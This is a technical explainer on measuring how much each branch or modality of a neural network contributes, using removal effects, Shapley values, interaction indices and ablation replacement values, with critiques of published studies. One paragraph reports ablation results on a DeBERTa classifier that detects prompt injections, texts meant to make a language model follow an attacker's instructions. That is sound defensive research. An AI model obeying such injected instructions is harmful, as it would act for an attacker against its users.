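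Removal effects alone do distinguish the networks, but they give two branches that can replace each other the same score as two branches that the network doesn't use. Keep-only effects have the opposite problem, because branches that need each other score zero. Using both measures resolves both cases. If both effects are zero, the branch has no effect alone or in the full network. A removal effect of 0 and a keep-only effect of 3 mean that the other branch can take over.

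Gradient times input matches the removal effect in every column because the score changes linearly, or not at all, as one branch's value falls from 1 to 0 while the other stays at 1. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, as they did for the switch-like score in the section on gradients.

With three or more branches, comparing a branch's removal and keep-only effects can still mislead. The difference between them is the sum of all the branch's interactions, which can cancel out. If A's overlap with B subtracts 1 point and combining it with C adds 1 point, A's removal and keep-only effects are equal, just as they would be if A interacted with neither.

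### Removing blocks from residual networks

Trained networks can come close to both extremes. A residual network is a long chain of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

$$y_i=y_{i-1}+f_i(y_{i-1})$$

A residual block's layers run in parallel with a skip connection, and their outputs are added, so the block can be treated as a branch. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 54-block residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs, then deleted one block at a time without further training, leaving the skip connection in place. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections.

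Deleting any single layer reduced VGG to guessing. VGG therefore resembles the case in which every part is needed, and the accuracy drops from deleting each layer add up to many times the accuracy it had above chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. A 66-block network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

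Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. Data can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. When they deleted ten of the network's 54 blocks, about one path in a thousand remained (the paper gives one in a million, but $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is 1/1,024), yet the error rate was still only about 20%. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks.

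They conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on each other. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that the blocks duplicate each other's work. Removing a block could also have a small effect because the block makes only a small correction. Comparing the effect of deleting ten blocks with the sum of the ten single effects would help separate the two explanations, but the single effects would have to be measured precisely, because effects too small to notice on a graph could still add up to several percentage points.

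### Compensation by the remaining components

When either of two branches is sufficient on its own, the branches are already redundant before one is removed. Removing one does not change the values the other produces, and the score stays at its maximum of 3 because the remaining branch is enough to reach it. In other networks, the remaining components change their behaviour after a removal, which is called compensation.

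McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. Its attention layers gather information from earlier words, and its MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, and the model computes its scores for the next word from the final sum. The researchers used prompts that can be completed with a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the word to which the model gave the highest probability.

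They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score through the final sum. The removal effect is the drop in the score when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts. They expected the removal effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

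To find the reason, they recalculated every layer's direct effect after each removal. In their examples, removing an attention layer such as layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the score of the most probable word lowered it less after the removal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early attention layer adds 2.0 to the score, a later one adds 0.5 and an MLP layer subtracts 0.8, for a total of 1.7. When the early layer is removed, the later one adds 1.7 and the MLP layer subtracts only 0.4, for a total of 1.3. The early layer's direct effect was 2.0, but its removal effect is only 0.4, because the changes in the other two layers offset 1.6 of the loss.

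This model showed compensation even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards having a backup. McGrath and colleagues describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal, and across the full set of prompts they found that compensation was only partial on average.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines the same phenomenon for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It measures the effect on the 2% of words where a head has the largest direct effect, and finds that its strength varies a lot between cases. Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the remaining values after a removal, as in the earlier example of layer normalisation. Suppose component A supplies the values 2 and 1, component B supplies 2 and 2, and the score is the first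 value of the sum divided by the root mean square of both values. With A and B present, the sum is (4, 3) and the score is 1.13, with 0.57 from each component. Without A, the sum is (2, 2) and the score is 1.00. B's values are unchanged, but its contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.00 because the divisor is smaller.

The interaction formula cannot separate redundancy from compensation, because it uses only the network's outputs and both make the interaction negative. One way to tell them apart is to remove the branch while holding the other components at the values they had in the full network. If the removal effect is large when the other components are held fixed and small when they can respond, they compensated. If it is small both times, the branch was already redundant in the full network or the network made little use of it.

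If branches exchange no information before fusion, removing one does not change the outputs of the others, so only the fusion step and later layers can compensate. If they exchange information earlier, for example through attention, the remaining branches can compensate too.

When removing a component has little effect, the reason is often unclear. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts designed to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They scored each attention head by its influence on the decision and removed the six highest-scoring heads. They did this for correctly detected attacks and for correctly accepted harmless prompts, using three versions of the score for each. On 30,000 examples, a third of them attacks, F1 (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that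 are correct) fell by only 0.007 to 0.015 from about 0.91. In one test, the classifier missed 257 more attacks but correctly accepted 50 more harmless prompts.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate or that the network contains redundant ones, but leave testing this to future work. The scores may also overstate these heads' influence, because they are computed by comparing each head's output directly with the final decision, although later layers can transform that output first. Bouger and colleagues call this the paper's main limitation.

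### Removing pairs and averaging their interactions

The simplest way to find overlap between two branches is to remove both at once. If $r_{AB}$ is the effect of removing the pair, then

$$r_{AB}-r_A-r_B=-I_{AB}$$

where $I_{AB}$ is now the interaction with all other branches present. In the invented network, this is 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Removing all single views and all pairs from ExoMiner would take 22 runs per star, about a third of the number needed for every combination.

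Even removing branches in pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of three branches suffices, so that $f=3\min(1,a+b+c)$, removing one or two of them leaves the score at 3. Every single and paired removal effect is therefore zero, although the network depends entirely on having at least one of the three.

The Shapley interaction index deals with this by averaging the interaction of a pair over all coalitions of the other branches. With three branches, it gives equal weight to the interaction with the third branch present and with it absent. For the three interchangeable branches, the interaction is 0 with the third present and −3 with it absent, so the index is −1.5 and reveals the overlap. However, computing the index requires evaluating every coalition, as the Shapley value does.

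Bai and colleagues calculated Shapley values and this index for Lluna, the system they trained on incomplete inputs. They measured the log probability of the correct answer in nats (units of the natural logarithm) and treated all answers as equally likely when no input was available. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos, the system receives images, sound and subtitles. The subtitles' average interaction with each of the other two inputs was +0.029, even though their average Shapley value of −0.007 suggests that they are useless or slightly harmful.

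These figures allow an estimate of the removal and keep-only effects. With three branches,

$$r_i=\phi_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I_{ij}+\tfrac16H(N)\qquad k_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I_{ij}+\tfrac16H(N)$$

where $H(N)$ is the three-way term. If that term is small, the subtitles raise the log probability by about 0.022 when sound and images are present and lower it by about 0.036 when they are the only input. The Shapley value is close to zero because it averages a gain and a loss.

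The contributions also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The median Shapley value of the subtitles was +0.035, and they were the largest contributor for 53% of the questions. Their average was negative, which suggests that they did a lot of damage on a minority of questions. The evidence for the interactions is weak. Each was positive for about 250 of the 478 questions (52.3%), while 478 coin tosses would typically give 239 heads, plus or minus 11. The figures also come from a single trained version of the system.

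The overlap is much clearer in Lluna's predictions of which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia. The average Shapley values were 0.231 for clinical data, 0.178 for PET scans and 0.094 for MRI scans, so PET seems almost twice as valuable as MRI. But PET overlaps heavily with the clinical data (average interaction −0.174), much more than MRI does (−0.002). The average interaction between PET and MRI was −0.049.

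According to the formula above, the average removal effects are 0.067 for PET and 0.069 for MRI, plus a three-way term that is the same for both. Losing either scan therefore reduces this system's performance by about the same amount when the other inputs are available, even though their Shapley values differ. The test set has only 50 patients, so the two effects may not be as close in other patients.

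Some of the overlap may come from the choice of output, because a log probability cannot rise above zero. In the earlier example, two branches each add 2 to a score. Their interaction is zero on the score but −0.46 on the log probability.

### Removing the interaction and keeping the branches

Instead of removing a branch, one can remove the interaction. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) introduces a method for this called EMAP, which finds the additive function closest to a trained model. A function of a text $t$ and an image $v$ is additive if it is the sum of one function of the text and another of the image. For a dataset of $N$ pairs, EMAP replaces the model's output on pair $i$ with

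$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the model's average output for this text over all images, the second is its average output for this image over all texts, and the third is its average output over all pairings. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the model's interactions between text and image did not help it classify these examples.

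Suppose a dataset has two captions and two images, each caption matches a different image, and a model gives matching pairs a score of 3 and mismatched pairs a score of 1. The average score is 2 for each caption, for each image, and overall, so EMAP gives every pair 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The additive version scores matches and mismatches the same because the model's success depended entirely on the interaction between caption and image.

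EMAP needs the model's output for all $N^2$ pairings of texts and images, which is a million for 1,000 examples. If the branches don't exchange information, though, each text and image needs to pass through its branch only once. Many of the pairings combine texts and images that would not normally occur together. Varshneya and colleagues note that EMAP also measures only the overall importance of interactions, so with several modalities it doesn't show which ones interact.

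Their own solution is a fusion layer, InTense, that learns a separate score for each modality and each combination while the network trains. It represents a combination by multiplying the features of the modalities involved. The researchers found that, without a correction, such networks greatly overstate interactions, even on artificial data that contain none. If one feature of the image branch is always 1, multiplying it by the text features reproduces the text features, so the combination's score includes what the text contributes alone. InTense prevents this by shifting the features so that their average is zero, which rules out a constant 1. With three modalities this isn't enough, because two features that are always equal and always +1 or −1 can each average zero and still have a product of 1. The researchers therefore adjust the products as well.

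### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The methods so far measure overlap in what the network does. Partial information decomposition measures overlap in what the branches' data reveal. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide about a target $Y$ into four parts:

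$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Redundant information $R$ about $Y$ is available from either source alone, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together. If the sources are two random bits and $Y$ is 1 exactly when they differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about $Y$, so all the information is synergistic. If the sources are copies of the same bit and $Y$ equals that bit, all the information is redundant.

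Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, apply this to the features inside models that combine images and text, with the model's output features as the target. Their definition of unique information considers every joint distribution $q$ that preserves the relationship between each source and the target:

$$U_1=\min_q I_q(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$$

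The sources may be related to each other in any way that fits this condition. The unique information of $X_1$ is the least information it can add to $X_2$ under any of the resulting distributions.

Under this definition, two sources that have the same relationship to the target both have zero unique information, because one of the permitted distributions makes them identical copies, and a copy adds no information. The paper seems to overlook this. For a target that is 1 only when two random bits are both 1, Amit and colleagues say that each bit provides some unique information, but under their definition the total of 0.811 bits consists of 0.311 redundant and 0.5 synergistic bits.

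The problem affects their contribution score, which is each modality's share of the unique information. They tested the score on two independent random inputs, and each got about 50%, whether the target was the sum or the product of the inputs. They take this as confirmation that the score works. But in each test both inputs have the same relationship to the target, so their true unique information is zero and the share is zero divided by zero. The 50% probably comes from small, equal estimation errors. Even without this problem, a share based only on unique information would leave out the redundant and synergistic parts that they designed the method to find.

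The four parts are more useful than the share, but redundant information does not imply a negative interaction. Suppose two streams, $a$ and $b$, always contain the same value and the network computes $1.5(a+b)$. The information is entirely redundant, yet removing either branch halves the score and the interaction is zero, because the network uses both copies although one would be enough. The interaction predicts how losing a branch will affect the trained network, while the redundant information suggests how well a network trained without that branch could do.

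## Turning removal effects into percentages

A removal effect has the same units as the output it is measured on, so effects are hard to compare between networks. A drop of 1.0 in a class score may be large in one network and trivial in another, and effects on a predicted survival time are in days. Researchers therefore often convert effects into contribution shares that add up to 100%.

In the invented network with branches A and B, A's share is 67% when calculated from the removal effects, 58% from the Shapley values and 56% from the keep-only effects. All three measures put A ahead of B by 0.5 points. The shares differ because the two branches' values add up to 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 respectively, and the same lead is a larger fraction of a smaller total.

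### Five ways to normalise

The choice of rule matters even more than the choice of measure. The table applies five rules to the removal effects of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Rule | Formula for branch $i$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum of absolute effects | $\lvert r_i\rvert/\sum_j\lvert r_j\rvert$ | 67% | 33% |
| Divide by the full output | $r_i/f(N)$ | 33% | 17% |
| Divide by the largest effect | $r_i/\max_j\lvert r_j\rvert$ | 100% | 50% |
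| Subtract the smallest effect, then divide by the sum | $(r_i-r_{\min})/\sum_j(r_j-r_{\min})$ | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax | $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ | 62% | 38% |

The first rule divides each effect by the sum of the effects, even if that sum doesn't equal the output. It gives B 33%, but removing B lowers the score by only a sixth, from 3.0 to 2.5. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule that gives the interaction between the branches its own share. For the invented network, the keep-only effects of 2.5 and 2.0 and the interaction of −1.5 would give 42% for A, 33% for B and 25% for the interaction.

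Dividing a branch's removal effect by the full output gives the percentage of the output that disappears when the branch is removed. These percentages needn't add up to 100%, and here they add up to 50% because the branches overlap. They are meaningful only if the output has a meaningful zero. Adding 3 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the full score from 3.0 to 6.0, so A's percentage falls from 33% to 17%.

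Accuracy has a meaningful zero, so a loss of accuracy can be expressed as a percentage. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that answer questions using video, audio and text. It replaced one modality at a time and divided the drop in accuracy by the accuracy with all three intact. On the benchmark's synthetic clips, the models lost an average of 22% of their accuracy with the wrong text, 7% with the wrong video and 1% with the wrong audio.

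Dividing each branch's effect by the largest effect shows how far that branch falls below the top one. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies this rule to the Shapley values of single pieces of video and text, because the scale of class scores varies between models. It then computes each modality's share of the total magnitude. It also computes the average magnitude per piece, because a modality with many pieces can have a large share even when each value is small, as the image with 10,000 noisy pixels did in the section on gradients.

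Subtracting the smallest effect guarantees that no share is negative, but it always gives the weakest branch 0%. With two branches whose effects differ, the shares are always 100% and 0%. Shapley values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 give shares of 67%, 33% and 0%, and so do values of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.

*ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train networks that can cope with missing data. During training, it hides each modality at random, hiding those with larger shares more often so that the network learns to use the others. A share of 0% does little harm here, because the method keeps every hiding rate between a minimum and a maximum, but it would be misleading as an explanation of the network. On prostate MRI with all three image types available, the method reached an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.831 for ordinary training.

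Softmax depends on the differences between effects, so it gives A 62% whether the effects come from removal, Shapley values or keep-only tests. Its weakness is that it also depends on the units. If every effect doubles, A's share rises from 62% to 73%, while the percentages from the other four rules don't change, provided the full output doubles too. If the output were a log probability, measuring it in bits instead of nats would raise A's share to 67%. Softmax also never gives a branch zero, so a branch with no effect gets 27% if the only other branch has an effect of 1.

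### Negative scores

The rules differ most when some scores are negative. Al Nazi and colleagues calculated Shapley values for their ten models, using accuracy as the output, and found a negative value for audio in seven of them. They published shares only for the three models without negative values.

Gemini 2.0 shows why this was sensible. From the benchmark's accuracies on synthetic clips, its Shapley values are 7.4 percentage points for video, −24.2 for audio and 24.8 for text. These add up to 8.0 points, so dividing by the plain sum would give text 310% and audio −302%. The other rules give results that look more reasonable but contradict each other:

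| Rule | Video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Subtracting the smallest value | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Softmax, with accuracy as a fraction | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| Softmax, with accuracy in percentage points | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Taking absolute values makes audio seem about as useful as text, although its Shapley value is negative. Subtracting the smallest value makes audio look irrelevant. The two softmax rows use the same numbers in different units.

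Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that audio is harmful in most models, but nearly all of Gemini 2.0's signed value of −24.2 comes from one comparison. When all three modalities contain unrelated content, the benchmark usually counts declining to answer as correct, and Gemini 2.0 was right 81.8% of the time. When only the audio is intact, the correct response is usually to answer the question, and the model was right 10.2% of the time. This drop of 71.6 points has a weight of one third in the Shapley average, so it contributes −23.9. With video and text intact, replacing the audio changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

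Gemini 2.0 clearly made poor use of audio alone, but the size of its negative value also depends on how often it declined to answer when all modalities were wrong. The same pattern appears across the models, where the three with positive audio values also have the lowest accuracy when all modalities are wrong. This is visible in the eight accuracies behind the Shapley values but would be lost in any percentage share.

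### Masking one piece at a time

*What are You Looking at?* (Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a removal method for medical networks that produces shares directly. It masks small pieces of each modality instead of removing a whole branch.

The method first runs the network on a complete example. It then masks one piece of the input, such as an image patch, a word or a table entry, runs the network again and records the absolute change in every output. After restoring that piece, it masks the next one. It adds up the changes for all the pieces of a modality and averages these sums over the test examples:

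$$D_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\sum_c\big|p_c^k-p_c^k(i,l)\big|\qquad m_i=\frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j+\epsilon}$$

Here $p_c^k$ is output $c$ for example $k$, $p_c^k(i,l)$ is the same output with piece $l$ of modality $i$ masked, $h_i$ is the number of pieces in that modality, and $m_i$ is the modality's share. The constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-7}$, prevents division by zero. A masked image patch takes the average colour of the image, and a masked number in a table takes the average over the dataset.

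The method needs no correct answers, since it measures only how much the output changes. Gapp and colleagues applied it to three tasks:

- Chest X-rays: assigning 14 labels, mostly diseases, from an X-ray and a written report, for 3,677 patients. The researchers removed the names of the labels from the reports, and masked 196 image patches and each word.
- Retina: assigning 14 labels from a photograph of the eye and seven table entries, such as age and insulin use, with 16,266 photographs. They masked 240 patches and each table entry.
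- Head and neck tumours: predicting the time until relapse from the tumour's outline in a CT scan and nine table entries, for 444 patients. They masked eight large blocks and each table entry.

Each network had an image branch, either a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT), and a branch for text or tabular data, either the language model LLaMA II or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). The table lists the image's share first.

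| Network | Chest X-rays (image : text) | Retina (image : table) | Tumours (image : table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + LLaMA II | 18 : 82 | | |
| ViT + LLaMA II | 13 : 87 | | |
| ResNet + MLP | 59 : 41 | 92 : 8 | 65 : 35 |
| ViT + MLP | 2 : 98 | 67 : 33 | 0 : 100 |

Gapp and colleagues observe that a modality with a larger share tends to perform better when a network is trained on it alone, though they don't present this as a validation. The pattern holds in six of the eight cases. One exception is the tumour network with a ViT, where the image's share is zero. A ViT trained on the images alone ranked patients better than an MLP trained on the table alone, with a c-index of 0.678 against 0.572. (The c-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model orders correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) The combined network reached only 0.605. This supports Gapp and colleagues'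 view that the network had stopped using the image, although the test set had only 89 patients.

The other exception is the chest X-ray network with a ResNet and an MLP. Its image share is 59%, but a ResNet trained on the images alone reached an AUC of 0.677, while an MLP trained on the text alone reached 0.921. The combined network reached 0.892, slightly less than the text alone. The 59% share means that masking the image patches caused 59% of the total change in output, and a change counts equally whether it makes the prediction better or worse. The share therefore doesn't show that the image provides 59% of the useful information, or even that it improves the predictions.

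Adding up the changes over all the outputs can also hide what determined a particular diagnosis. For one patient with a catheter, the ViT + LLaMA II network correctly predicted the label "support devices". The word "catheter" had a larger effect on that label than any other word in the report, but it had the smallest average effect over all 14 labels. The words "no" and "acute" had the largest average effects.

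### Whether the size of the patches matters

Gapp and colleagues write that larger patches do not "substantially" change the estimated contribution. But masking pieces of an image separately can give a very different result from masking all of it at once, even in a tiny network.

Suppose an image has two patches, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the text has one word, $w$. All three have the value 1 when present and 0 when masked. In the first network, either patch can replace the other:

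$$f=3\min(1,\,p_1+p_2)+w$$

Masking one patch changes nothing, but masking both lowers the output by 3. In the second network, the patches cancel:

$$f=3p_1-3p_2+w$$

Masking either patch changes the output by 3, but masking both changes nothing. In both networks, masking the word changes the output by 1.

| | Patches back each other up | Patches cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate patch effects | 0 | 6 |
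| Effect of masking the whole image | 3 | 0 |
| Image share with separate patches | 0% | 86% |
| Image share with the whole image | 75% | 0% |

The branches in these networks don't interact with each other, so the differences come entirely from how the method divides the image.

Real images are less extreme, but the paper's appendix shows that patch size can matter in practice. Gapp and colleagues varied the number of pieces for the ResNet + MLP chest X-ray network, which they chose because it seemed to use both modalities fairly evenly. The image share was 59% with 196 image patches and single words, but 24% with 16 pieces for each modality, so the choice of pieces changed which modality appeared to matter more.

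The appendix also suggests why. Dividing the text into more pieces lowered its share, so the sum of its effects must have fallen, as it does when words carry the same information. This seems plausible because medical reports often repeat findings. Dividing the image into more patches mostly raised its share, which is consistent with patches whose effects cancel or depend on each other. The share may also have risen because every mask disturbs the output slightly, and 196 small disturbances add up when their absolute values are taken. Gapp and colleagues had warned that very small patches would instead make the image look unimportant. This may still happen with single pixels, but it did not happen in their tests, which used up to 256 patches.

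They recommend using the same number of pieces for each modality, half the largest number the coarsest modality allows. For the chest X-rays, this gives 16. They call the result optimal, but they had no known true contribution to compare it with. The retina experiment used 240 patches and seven table entries, which doesn't follow this recommendation, so the image's 92% share may also be too high. Masking single pieces is useful for finding important words or patches, but these results are a further reason to remove each whole branch at once when measuring its share.

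### Softmax shares in a detector of fake speech

Viakhirev and colleagues calculated contribution shares for their fake-speech detector, AASIST3, from a second classifier, not by removing components, and several of their choices affect the percentages.

The detector has four branches, each with three components, and two global attention modules. For each of these 14 components, the researchers measured how its activity varied and kept the ten largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describe the amount of variation in the main directions. The second classifier used decision trees to identify the kind of fake from these 140 numbers, and Shapley values divided its output among the components. With $\phi_i$ as the average Shapley value of component $i$, the confidence score of branch $b$ is

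$$C_b=\frac{\big|\sum_{i\in b}\phi_i\big|}{1+\text{std}_{i\in b}(\phi_i)}$$

The denominator lowers a branch's score if its components have very different values. Finally, softmax turned the scores of the four branches and two modules into shares.

If all six branches had the same score, each would get 16.7%. The largest share for any of the 13 kinds of fake was between 19.5% and 26.2%, so even the "dominant" branch was not far above an equal split. Softmax can narrow the differences between shares. If five branches scored 1.5 and the sixth scored zero, the sixth would still get about 4%. But softmax doesn't explain the small differences here, because for the fake labelled A09, dividing the summed Shapley values directly gives the leading branch 23%, practically the same as its published share.

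Viakhirev and colleagues nevertheless use different labels for strategies with nearly equal shares. They call the detector's strategy "specialization" when the largest share is above 20% and "consensus" when it is below, so A19, at 20.1%, is labeled specialization and A16, at 19.8%, is labeled consensus.

The narrow confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the published shares. The paper gives the leading share for A09 as 22.9% ± 0.1 in its main results, 25.5% in the text and 31.2% in a comparison of different denominators. The interval covers only variation between recordings and is much smaller than the differences between these figures.

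The confidence scores have the same problem. The abstract and text give different values from the main results table:

| Kind of fake | Abstract or text | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| A09 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| A08 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| A18 | 1.33 | 2.08 |

The values in the results table fit the published shares better. Each global module has only one component, so its score is its Shapley value. For A08, these values are 0.74 and 0.86. A branch with a score of 0.33 would get a smaller share than either module, but the branch in question got the largest share. The difference affects the paper's argument, which contrasts the detector's strong signal for A09 with its weak signal for A08. The A09 score is almost five times the A08 score in the abstract, but less than twice the A08 score in the results table.

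A dominant share doesn't mean that a branch can do the job alone, as the keep-only test described earlier showed. The table compares its results with the full detector's error rates:

| Kind of fake | Branch kept | Error rate of the full detector | Error rate with one branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | B2 | 17.3% | 67.6% |
| A17 | B1 | 14.3% | 66.8% |
| A18 | B0 | 28.6% | 63.3% |

For A18, the researchers kept branch B0, although B1 has the largest share in the results table. They describe their scores as statistical associations that do not establish causes.

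A large share doesn't indicate good performance either. Across the 13 kinds of fake, the rank correlation between the largest share and the error rate was only 0.08.

### What to report beside a percentage

Percentage shares don't show the size of the total being divided. In Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark, text had a share of 64% in the model Uni-MoE-2 and 44% in VideoLLaMA2. But the Shapley values added up to 45 percentage points of accuracy in Uni-MoE-2 and 75 in VideoLLaMA2, so text contributed more in VideoLLaMA2 (33 points) than in Uni-MoE-2 (29 points), despite its smaller share. Reports that give shares should therefore also give the effects in their original units and the outputs with all branches and with none.

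The sign is as easy to report as the percentage. Hasić and colleagues use percentages only for display and keep the signed effects for analysis, because absolute values hide negative effects and cancellation. They also compare each example's signed effects with those of the training examples, since a large share isn't suspicious in itself. In one case, a network diagnosed a collapsed lung although the written report ruled it out, and the image's share was 86.8%. The signed effects were unusual for that network, which prompted a closer look at the image. The network had relied on a tube visible in the X-ray, and editing out the tube changed the diagnosis.

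Small errors in the effects can cause large errors in the shares. If the removal effects in the invented network are 1.0 and 0.5, each uncertain by 0.3, A's share could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) proposes intervals for the Shapley values of modalities. A simpler approach is to resample the test examples many times with replacement and recalculate the shares each time. Al Nazi and colleagues used this kind of resampling for their accuracies and found intervals with an average width of 9.6 percentage points, which is more than the total of 8.0 points that would be split into shares for Gemini 2.0.

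The percentages also depend on whether effects are averaged before or after they are converted to shares. Suppose the effects of A and B are 10 and 0 for one patient and 0 and 1 for another. A's shares are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. But if the effects are averaged first, as in Gapp and colleagues' method, A's share is 91%. Averaging the shares gives every patient equal weight, while averaging the effects first gives more weight to patients whose outputs changed more.

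If all the effects are zero, as they are for two branches that can replace each other, there is no total to divide into shares. Softmax would give each branch 50%, and Gapp and colleagues' formula would give both 0%, because of the small constant in the denominator. Hasić and colleagues treat the shares as undefined, which is clearer. Near-zero effects are more likely to mislead, since 0.00001 and 0.00003 produce ordinary-looking shares of 25% and 75%.

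A useful report on the invented network could include the class score with both branches (3.0) and with neither (0), and the drop in score from removing A (1.0) and from removing B (0.5). It could then include A's share of the summed absolute removal effects (67%), an interval for that share, and the replacement value.

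## What to put in place of the removed branch

A network normally cannot run with a branch's value missing, so the effect of removing a branch is always measured relative to a replacement value that the experimenter chose.

Covert and colleagues describe removal methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it records, and how it summarises the results. These choices are independent, so two methods can match on two and differ on the third. For example, the permutation test and the conditional permutation test both remove one feature at a time and record the loss over a dataset. The permutation test replaces the feature with values from randomly chosen examples, while the conditional version uses values that fit the example's other features.

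### Five replacement values

Let $h_B$ be the output of branch $B$ on the example being tested, and let $h_R$ be the outputs of the other branches. A prime marks values from other examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them.

| Replacement | Output without the branch | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f(0,\,h_R)$ | Zeros, whether or not the branch ever produces them |
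| Training mean | $f(\mathbb{E}[h_B'],\,h_R)$ | The branch's average output |
| Another example | $\mathbb{E}[f(h_B',\,h_R)]$ | A real output of the branch, but for an unrelated example |
| Conditional draw | $\mathbb{E}[f(h_B',\,h_R)\mid h_R'=h_R]$ | An output of the branch for an example on which the other branches have the same values |
| Optimal constant | $f(a^*,\,h_R)$ | The one fixed value that does the least damage |

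Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They choose the constant that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible, on average, to its original outputs:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(a,h_R),\,f(h_B,h_R)\big)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, with the full network's output as the target. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

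As with zeros, replacing a branch's input with its mean can give a different result from replacing the branch's output with its mean. Suppose a branch computes $\max(0,x)$, and its input is 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. The mean input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the mean output is 0.5.

### A branch that always outputs 5

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Branch A outputs 1 for half of the patients and −1 for the rest, and branch B outputs 5 for every patient. The fusion layer computes

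$$f=3a+2b-10$$

Training has set the constant to −10, which cancels B's usual contribution. For a patient with $a=1$, the score is 3. Replacing B's output with zero lowers the score to −7, a removal effect of 10. Replacing B's output with its mean, 5, leaves the score at 3.

Zeroing shows what would happen if the branch failed and sent zeros, or if an engineer deleted it and left the rest of the network unchanged. Mean replacement shows what the network gains from differences in the branch's output between patients. Here it gains nothing, since the engineer could delete B, change the constant from −10 to 0, and get exactly the same scores. Zeroing would therefore be a poor way to decide whether B's output carries any information about a patient.

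Replacing a branch's output with its mean can also mislead. Suppose a branch outputs +1 for half of the patients and −1 for the rest, and the next layer squares this value. The square is always 1, so the branch again gives the network no information. But the mean is 0, which the branch never outputs, and using it changes the square from 1 to 0 for every patient. Using another patient's value or the optimal constant, which is either 1 or −1, leaves the square at 1.

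Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant for squared error if the later layers respond linearly to the replaced value, with coefficients that are independent of it. Most networks are not linear in this way, so the mean may be far from the best constant.

### Lost information and disturbance

The main objection to removing a single branch, as with the coalitions in a Shapley value, is that the network receives an input unlike those it was trained on. A large effect may therefore come from the lost information, the unusual input, or both.

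Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the disturbance "spoofing". Spoofing can happen when the replacement carries information about a different example, as another patient's scan does, or when it conflicts with the other branches and produces a combination that did not occur in training.

A realistic replacement value can still spoof the network, meaning that it misleads the network as well as removing information. Consider a classifier that depends entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's normal value for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

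The optimal constant gives the smallest increase in loss of any replacement that is independent of the example. A constant contains no information about the individual example, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage cannot come from lost information. Values from random examples do as much damage on average as the same values used as constants, so they cannot do better than the best constant.

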